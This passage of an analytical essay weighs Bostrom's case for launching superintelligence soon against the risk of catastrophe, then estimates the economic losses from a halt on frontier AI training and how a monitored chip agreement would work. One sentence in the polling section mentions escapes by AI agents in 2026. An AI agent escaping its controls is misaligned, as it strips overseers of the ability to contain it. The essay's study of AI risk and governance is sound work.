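Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He called it one possible component of a fuller view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where delegates for rival ethical theories bargain over what to do. He had worked out the impersonal view in earlier papers such as "Astronomical Waste", and he considers it normal in philosophy to study one position at a time. Habryka accepted this approach but said the paper doesn't stick to it. The paper states without qualification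 that the right comparison for superintelligence is surgery for a fatal condition. It does name its perspective in the abstract and disclaims any policy recommendation near the end, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily miss both.

### Killing 97 percent to save 3

One commenter based an objection on footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper, which allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. In the launch-now-or-never version, launching is acceptable at risks of up to about 97 percent. It would also seem acceptable, then, to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

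The commenter then argued that the original gamble is even worse than the massacre, because a surviving 3 percent could have children and rebuild, which is impossible after extinction. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the massacre. The commenter allowed for changes that make the massacre fairer, such as choosing the survivors at random or keeping families and friends together.

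Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models add some of what it omits. He also saw reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. Egalitarians could object to such a lottery even if everyone had faced the same odds, because it would leave some people dead and others with centuries to live.

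The first answer only partly succeeds. Bostrom labels these limits "acceptable AI-risk" in his tables, and in his abstract he calls high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting". The commenter also pointed out that the later models only make the number smaller. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 5 percent yearly safety progress, launch in the basic model happens at a risk of about 32 percent. The equivalent massacre would kill more than 2.6 billion people.

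The distinction between killing and allowing progress is a better defense for a government that declines to ban superintelligence than for the company that launches it. The company would be doing something that might kill everyone, though not intentionally. Bostrom's point about inequality explains some of the horror at the massacre, but it doesn't answer the claim that extinction is worse for those who care about the future.

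Consent may explain more. If 100 patients with a fatal disease each choose an operation that kills 32 of them and cures the rest, the surgeon has wronged nobody, but forcing the operation on them would be a crime even if the result were the same. The objection therefore counts more against the idea that somebody may impose the gamble because the average outcome is good than against the claim that a well-informed person might choose to take it.

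### Who gains from haste

Bostrom acknowledges that the best date to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. Old and sick people are more likely to die during a delay, while healthy young people can wait for a safer launch. The table uses his basic model to show how large the difference is. It assumes that safety improves by 10 percent a year, that each person's chance of dying doubles every eight years, and that a successful launch makes people of every age young again at once.

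| Age | Chance of dying this year | Best wait if risk is now 20% | Best wait if risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 17 years | 22 years |
| 50 | 0.4% | 9½ years | 14 years |
| 70 | 2% | 1½ years | 6.7 years |
| 80 | 5% | none | 2.8 years |

If everyone voted by these figures and the risk were 20 percent, about half the world's people would want to wait roughly 17 years or longer. The wait that maximizes everyone's combined expected years is shorter, a little over 11 years, because older people lose so much from each year of delay.

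By the same method, someone with an even chance of dying within a year should accept an immediate launch at any risk below about 87 percent. But that figure holds only if the cure is ready on launch day. If it took five years to arrive, only about 3 percent of such patients would live to receive it, compared with nearly three-quarters of the 80-year-olds. For almost all of these patients, the launch would only add a risk of dying sooner. So the people whom supporters of speed mention most often may gain little from it, while those with five or ten years left may gain the most.

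Love for relatives also changes these dates. Bostrom thinks the effects on old and young roughly cancel out, but they cancel less fully within a family. Suppose an 80-year-old cares as much about each of her three 30-year-old grandchildren as about herself. At a 20 percent risk, she should want to wait a little over four years instead of launching at once. If the grandchildren also value all four lives equally, they should want the same date, which is nearly 13 years sooner than they would choose if they considered only themselves.

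Poor people have a different reason to want superintelligence soon. Someone whose life is hard has less to lose if it goes wrong and could gain more from a world of plenty. In Bostrom's model, such a person should therefore accept a higher risk from launching it.

Bostrom adds that poor people can also expect to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but does not close it. This gap matters most if the choice is between launching now and never. If the choice is when to launch, the relevant figure is how many people will die during the delay. Because their populations are so young, low-income countries have lower death rates, at about 7 per 1,000 people each year compared with 9 or 10 in rich countries. In the basic model, those death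 rates mean that low-income countries should launch at a risk of 5.6 percent and rich ones at about 7.6 percent. Poor countries as a whole therefore have less reason to hurry for the sake of survival, though they may still have more reason to hurry for the sake of income.

The argument assumes that a successful launch would be good for everyone. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant feared that powerful people would align superintelligence to themselves and rule everyone else forever. Another replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. Others answered that some people enjoy dominating others whether or not they gain anything else from it. People who already have little power would be the most exposed to this, so launching may be a worse gamble for them than it is in Bostrom's model.

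### Priority for the worse off

Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. This goes beyond diminishing marginal utility, because a prioritarian would rather give a hundred dollars to a poor person than to a rich one even if the money would do each of them the same amount of good.

Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want superintelligence sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and mostly gain from speed. Suppose half of a population is 30 and half is 80, with the death rates in the table. In the basic model, launch then occurs at a risk of about 19 percent if everyone counts equally, and about 24 percent if the older group counts double.

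People can dispute whether an 80-year-old is worse off than a 30-year-old, since the 80-year-old has fewer years left but has already lived 50 more. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

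He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which are the same for those two patients. By that measure, people now around 80 in rich countries may be the worst off. Children can expect decades of medical progress, while people over 100 have already lived longer than most children will. In poor countries the pattern is less clear, because many newborns die.

An opposing view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that about seventy years of life is enough. On this view, dying at 40 is a great misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The bioethicists' idea of "fair innings" is similar, except that the fair share of years would rise if everyone began living to 500, while a full cup would still be about seventy years.

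Accepting the full cup removes most of the benefit of superintelligence. At the death rates in the table, a 30-year-old can expect to live about 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, so a launch that prevented nearly all early deaths would add fewer than three. If the only alternative were never to launch, this person should refuse any risk above about 7 percent, compared with 97 percent without the full cup. If superintelligence also made every year twice as good, the limit would be about 54 percent. A 75-year-old would have little to gain from a longer life, so a prioritarian who accepted the full cup would worry mainly about young people and would want a later launch.

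Bostrom thinks people find the full cup attractive because old age now usually brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. If 90-year-olds were healthy and their friends were still alive, he sees no reason why more years should stop being valuable. He cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or older. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The relatives and others who might have to decide for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. The study is good evidence against assuming that old people have had enough of life, but much weaker evidence that they would want centuries more or would put their grandchildren at risk to get them.

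### What consent could mean

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Haggstrom argues that it is wrong to launch superintelligence without the informed consent of the people it might kill. He accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a complete ban, which even he finds somewhat excessive, but he wants it from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and takes this as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset".

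Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly addresses this. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision about an operation, but someone can still analyze the options to inform it. He left open who should decide about superintelligence, and he expects the process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defense of doing the analysis, but he doesn't say what a company or government should do if most people refuse.

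Unlike a patient's decision, a vote on superintelligence would also bind the people who lost it. If 60 percent of people voted to wait, some of the other 40 percent would die during a delay they had not agreed to. If the majority voted to launch instead, the minority would face a risk of death without having agreed to it.

Still, most of us think that exposing others to a deadly risk needs a stronger justification than withholding a possible cure. Haggstrom's demand for majority support may even be too weak by that standard, since doctors can't test a dangerous drug on a whole town just because most residents voted for it. His demand is very strict compared with ordinary politics. Governments approve nuclear power stations and research on dangerous viruses without asking most of the world, although none of those projects is likely to kill everyone.

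A vote would also have to be informed, but expert forecasts of human extinction from AI range from well under 1 percent to near certainty. It would exclude future generations and, if limited to adults, the nearly one third of the world's people who are under 18. The result could also depend on the options on the ballot. Suppose 35 percent of people want to launch superintelligence as soon as possible, 40 percent want to wait until it is safe, and 25 percent want never to launch it. No option has a majority. But waiting would beat an early launch by 65 to 35 if those who want never to launch preferred waiting, and would beat a permanent ban by 75 to 25 if those who want an early launch preferred waiting. A temporary ban could therefore have more consent behind it than either alternative, even though it wasn't most people's first choice.

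### What people say they want

Polls from 2025 suggest that most people in the United States and Britain would not have consented to an early launch. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, and 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, and 60 percent favored outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

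Gallup's survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025 asked about a tradeoff between safety and speed, though a vague one. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. None of these figures shows how people would weigh extra deaths from cancer against a stated chance of extinction. The 64 percent also combines people who would lift a ban with people who never would, although that difference matters most to the cost of delay. All three polls came before the escapes by AI agents in 2026, which may have made people more cautious.

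Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not match their interests. They may be wrong about the risk or about how good life could become, or they may give the answer that sounds respectable. Haggstrom thinks overriding their answers on these grounds would be a kind of paternalism he can't accept. He suspects an ordinary person would think it mad to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in order to live to 1,000, and wouldn't answer 20 percent or even 1 percent.

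Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how much people care what happens to humanity after they die. Habryka pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He was sure that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on either problem, and leave large debts to later generations. He thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" is a better description of what governments do than concern for all possible future people. Both can be right, because Habryka needs to show only that people care somewhat about what happens after they die.

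In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people think extinction is uniquely bad. They asked 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only about a quarter chose the latter, as someone should if they think extinction is uniquely bad because it also ends the future.

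Someone discussing Bostrom's paper cited this result as evidence that most people care mainly about those now alive. But participants' answers depended on the scenario. Nearly half found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and most did when they learned that humanity would otherwise go on to a much better future. People seem to focus on the billions of deaths and overlook the future unless something reminds them of it. Those who expect superintelligence to create a utopia are predicting the kind of future that most participants cared about losing.

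Many people may not want very long lives either. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would choose medical treatments that slowed aging and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said they would not, and 38 percent said they would. Some of those who refused may have imagined decades of frailty, and many would presumably still accept a cure for cancer. But people who don't want to live to 120 could decline the treatments, whereas they could not opt out of the risk of extinction from launching superintelligence.

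## Stranded investment and economic disruption from a halt

A ban would also impose losses on those who have invested in AI. Economists call an investment stranded when a rule or market change ends its intended use and it loses its value early. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October.

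Three of the four now spend more than their businesses bring in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but fell $45 billion short a year later. They have borrowed much of the difference.

The companies that develop the models have promised to buy far more computing than they can yet pay for. In February, OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, but a July presentation to investors gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Observer's *Dario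 Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion over a decade and must pay about 80 percent of it whether or not it uses the computing. Later estimates reach $807 billion, but they mix fixed debts with optional purchases, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

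These totals greatly overstate what a halt would destroy. Most of the money is for unbuilt data centers, and a supplier that loses a contract also saves the cost of building. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein counts $614 billion in OpenAI contracts by 2030, but OpenAI would owe the money only as suppliers delivered the capacity (IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Adding the developers' commitments to the cloud companies' spending also counts the same money twice. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft (Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*), which spends such income on data centers.

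### Chips for training and chips for serving

The proposed bans would leave existing models in use, so how much investment a ban would strand depends on how many chips run those models and how many train new ones.

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Some of that 66 percent could continue under a ban, since employees using Claude put the same demands on chips as customers do. Epoch AI estimated a similar split for OpenAI in 2024, with about $5 billion for research and $2 billion for serving users.

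The share of chips used for training and research is probably lower across the industry, because many cloud customers never train a large model. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that running models for users would take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. Training and research therefore use somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the chips.

Most of these chips could switch from training models to running them for users. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections until a cluster can run models but not train them. This would waste the expensive networking, but the processors would still work. Anthropic also reports that its customers want more computing than it can supply.

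But a sudden switch would create a glut. Moving all training chips to serving would increase the supply for serving by half if a third of chips now do training, and triple it if two-thirds do. Prices would fall, and owners would lose money even on chips that were never used for training. Customers would gain most of what the owners lost, because they would pay less to use the same models, so this part of the loss is mainly a transfer.

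### Chips lose their value anyway

Chips lose much of their value long before they stop working. Each new generation does more computing for the same money and electricity, so older chips earn less. Renting an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, cost as much as $8 an hour that year and roughly $2 to $3 by 2025. Meta spreads the cost of its servers over five and a half years, and Alphabet over six. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of some servers' useful life from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argues that two to three years would be more realistic.

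A halt could slow this decline. If chipmakers sold fewer new chips, the old ones would face less competition and stay useful for longer.

Buildings, cooling systems and power connections last for decades and have other uses. A company could fill a data center with ordinary cloud servers, and many utilities have long lists of customers waiting for electricity. But an owner could struggle to find another tenant for a remote site designed around one AI developer. Alphabet has said that about 60 percent of its capital spending goes to servers and 40 percent to data centers and networking.

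### How much a halt would strand

The four largest spenders spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, and will spend about $730 billion in 2026. A rough estimate of what they will have left assumes that three-quarters of this spending is for AI, as the research firm CreditSights has estimated, and that 60 percent of the AI spending buys chips and servers. If chips and servers lose their value evenly over five years and everything else over twenty, the companies will end 2026 with AI chips and servers worth about $480 billion and buildings, power and networks worth about $390 billion.

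The table compares a halt on frontier training with a halt that also caps total computing power. The shares lost are assumptions.

| | Frontier training only | Training and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips affected | A third to two-thirds switch to serving | A quarter to two-thirds go dark |
| Value those chips lose | 20–50% | All of it |
| Loss on chips | $32–160 billion | $120–320 billion |
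| Loss on buildings, power and networks | Little | $40–160 billion (10–40%) |
| Total | About $30–160 billion | About $160–480 billion |

Even the highest figure is less than the four companies will spend in 2026, and equals about 1.5 percent of a year's American GDP. It would be higher if it included Oracle, SpaceX and Chinese companies, and lower under Burry's assumption about chip lives, because the chips would already have lost more of their value.

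The length of a halt affects stranded investment less than it affects deaths or lost growth. If the training chips stood idle for six months, their owners would lose $20–40 billion. All of today's chips would reach the end of their useful lives within about five years anyway, so an eighty-year ban would strand hardly more of them than a five-year ban.

### What MIRI's agreement would do with existing chips

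The proposal by Scher and colleagues would keep most chips running. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it at a monitored site. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger center, but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

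Inspectors would check that the chips ran only permitted work, such as existing models. They could use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off, so the loss would depend on how well inspection worked. The drafters think better monitoring equipment could take two to five years to develop, although cruder versions might be ready within months.

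Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the chips. The United States and China, the governments in charge, could limit production to replacing old chips and a modest expansion. This limit could cost chipmakers more than the halt on training. Replacing the chips that the four companies bought from 2024 to 2026 would cost about $125 billion a year if spread over five years. The companies are spending roughly $330 billion on AI chips in 2026, so sales to them would fall by about three-fifths.

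The drafters considered destroying the chips or banning new ones, either of which would make it harder for a country to break the agreement quickly. They chose monitoring because they expect existing AI to keep bringing large benefits. They acknowledge that even this version would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

### How the losses would spread

Shareholders would lose first, and their losses would far exceed the value of the chips. In late 2025, JPMorgan analysts counted 30 AI-related companies that made up 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Much of that value comes from businesses a ban would not affect, such as Amazon's shops and Google's search advertising, but some of it depends on hopes for much more powerful AI and could disappear in a day.

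Markets have already withstood a loss more than eight times the highest estimate of stranded equipment. In November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week and then regained some of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the swings larger by cutting their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. It warned that a worse shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

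Lenders could also lose money in a halt. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). Their debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion (Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026)). Many of these commitments do not appear as debt in their accounts. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data center, which a technology company then leases and partly guarantees.

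Amazon and Microsoft could probably honor their guarantees during a halt. The weaker borrowers are specialist firms that rent out AI chips and have borrowed at high interest rates, and the Bernstein analyst expects these firms to suffer most if computing becomes plentiful. If they defaulted, part of the loss would fall on private credit funds, which lend on behalf of pension funds and insurers.

Pension funds would also lose on shares. If a fund keeps half its money in the S&P 500 and the AI-related shares in the index fall by half, the fund loses about 11 percent. Unlike a worker decades from retirement, someone about to retire on personal savings could not wait for a recovery.

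A halt would leave construction workers with less work and equipment suppliers with fewer orders. American spending on data center construction ran at about $40 billion a year in 2025, roughly 2 percent of all construction spending. Electricians could often move to work on power lines, factories or housing, though perhaps not in the same town. Data centers employ few people once they are finished, so more of the lost jobs would be in building them than in running them.

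The largest job losses would come from a general recession. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers and software was 4 percent of American GDP but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. These figures overstate how much the economy depended on AI. Much of the equipment was imported, which reduces its contribution to GDP, and Furman thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere.

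### A ban compared with a crash

Official forecasts cover a fall in AI share prices, not a ban. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall, combined with tighter lending, would lower world growth by 0.4 percentage points. In 2025 Gita Gopinath, the Fund's former deputy head, estimated that a crash on the scale of the one after 2000 would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. Americans would then spend less, cutting US growth by about two percentage points even before any fall in investment.

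As a rule of thumb, two percent less output raises American unemployment by about one percentage point, or 1.7 million people. Some would suffer for years. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers if unemployment was low at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

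A ban could do less damage than this. Share prices usually crash because investors decide a product will earn less than they expected. A halt on training would leave existing models just as useful to customers and relieve developers of their largest expense.

Anthropic is a good test because it has large sales and large fixed bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half, a share that would leave about $54 billion a year for computing and staff. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic can end one of these, a SpaceX contract worth about $37 billion a year, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Revenue would have to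 rise by about a fifth to cover the remaining $66 billion a year, before Anthropic paid its employees. With $131 billion in hand, it would have several years to find the extra customers, though competition from free models could push its prices down.

OpenAI would be in more danger, because it still needs new money from investors, who might stop funding it once they no longer expected better models.

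In other ways a ban would be worse than a crash. After a crash, new owners can buy chips cheaply and use them as the previous owners had planned, but during a ban nobody could use them for frontier training. Central banks might also have little room to help. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank raised interest rates in October 2026 for the first time in more than three years and expects inflation of nearly 5 percent in 2027. However, the Bank also thinks AI companies' borrowing may be raising interest rates for everyone else, and a halt would remove much of that pressure.

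### Telecoms, oil and nuclear power

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. By 2002 the sector had lost about $2 trillion in share value and half a million American jobs, according to the sociologist Paul Starr. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, went bankrupt with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million.

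The wider damage was smaller than one would expect from those numbers. American output fell by less than 1 percent in the recession of 2001, although unemployment rose from about 4 percent to 6.3 percent by mid-2003. The cables outlasted the companies that owned them and carried internet traffic for decades. AI chips would not last that long, so a halt would waste more of the equipment, although the power connections and buildings would stay useful for longer, more like the cables.

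Governments also impose losses on investors deliberately through climate policy. In 2022 Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues estimated that a plausible change in expectations about climate policy would wipe out more than $1 trillion of future oil and gas profits. Most of the loss would fall on private investors in rich countries, many of them invested through pension funds. This estimate measures lost profits rather than the cost of equipment, so it is more comparable to the fall in AI share prices than to the $160–480 billion of stranded chips and buildings. Oil companies would have decades to run down their wells, whereas an AI ban might take effect within months.

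Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power is the best guide to compensation for a halt. In late 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of twelve years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it reversed the decision and immediately shut several of them. The operators reportedly wanted about €19 billion. In 2016 Germany's highest court upheld the shutdown and ruled that the operators deserved compensation only for investments made because of the extension in the few months before the reversal, and for rights to generate electricity that some could no longer use. In 2021 the government settled with the four operators for €2.4 billion, about an eighth of the reported claims.

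American law might give AI investors even less. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues mention such takings as one way to centralize chips. But their agreement would leave most chips with their owners and restrict only their use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court gave nothing to a brewer whose $10,000 brewery was worth at most $2,500 after Kansas banned alcohol. Modern courts also consider what an investor could reasonably have expected. An owner whom inspectors ordered to switch off a chip would have a stronger claim than one whose chip could still serve customers.

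### How much the losses should count

Money already spent is not a reason to continue. Suppose a company has put $10 billion into a training cluster and needs another $2 billion to finish it. If the finished cluster would produce $12 billion of benefits, stopping loses $10 billion of net benefits ($12 billion minus the $2 billion not yet spent). If it would produce only $1 billion, the company should stop even without a ban.

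The fall in share prices would also partly overlap with the loss from delayed growth. Investors value AI companies partly for the profits they expect from better AI, and those profits are a share of the growth that a delay would postpone. An objector who has already counted that growth would count part of it twice by adding the whole $20 trillion.

The recession is a separate loss, because it would harm people whose jobs have nothing to do with superintelligence. A 2 percent fall in American output for a year would cost about $1,900 per person, and $480 billion of stranded equipment would cost another $1,400. At Jones's value of up to $100,000 per American for each percentage point of extinction risk removed, a ban would justify these losses if it lowered the risk by about 0.03 points. If output stayed that low for three years, the required reduction would still be only about 0.07 points.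 The simple count of deaths requires a reduction of 0.75 points for each year of delay, so disruption adds little to the case against a ban unless the risk of catastrophe is tiny or superintelligence would have saved few lives. The losses would also be uneven, since someone who lost a job would lose many times $1,900.

Investment losses from a halt may matter more as an obstacle to passing a ban than as an argument against one. In 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a group that supports political candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Ordinary savers may also come to oppose a ban, because pension and index funds will buy many of the shares when Anthropic goes public. The offering could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the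 books*.

Investors might object less to a halt that applied to every company. A company that stopped alone could lose customers to a rival with a better model, while a general halt would let every company keep selling its existing models. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### Acting early and giving notice

Delaying a ban is likely to raise its cost. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Spending that much would increase the value of the AI chips and buildings a ban could affect by about three-quarters in a year, from $870 billion to more than $1.5 trillion. Even if spending stayed at its 2026 level, the value would grow by about two-fifths. Developers are also signing contracts that are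 harder to exit. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion to $266 billion in the first half of 2026.

A later ban might also have to cover more. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model exists, governments would have to restrict running models as well as training them, and chips that an earlier ban would have left in use could become worthless. Waiting would make a ban cheaper only if the market fell first, because investors would already have taken much of the loss.

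Advance notice would reduce the waste. If the four companies knew at the end of 2026 that a ban would start in two years, and bought no more AI chips in the meantime, ordinary aging would reduce the value of their existing chips from $480 billion to about $230 billion. Lenders could also collect some of what they are owed, and builders could finish their current projects.

But two years' notice would give developers time to train the most powerful model they could before the deadline, and that model might be the superintelligence the ban was supposed to prevent. States could also use the time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues raise that objection even to a phase-in of a few weeks, in which the largest data centers would have ten days to register and smaller ones another thirty.

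Governments could avoid most of this by stopping large training runs at once and limiting chip production gradually. Training is the dangerous part, and halting only training would strand the least equipment. Chipmakers, builders and lenders would have several years to adjust, as long as inspectors could distinguish training from running existing models. Governments could also announce now that they will not compensate anyone for training clusters ordered from today. If courts reasoned as the German court did, investors who went ahead after that warning would have a much weaker claim.
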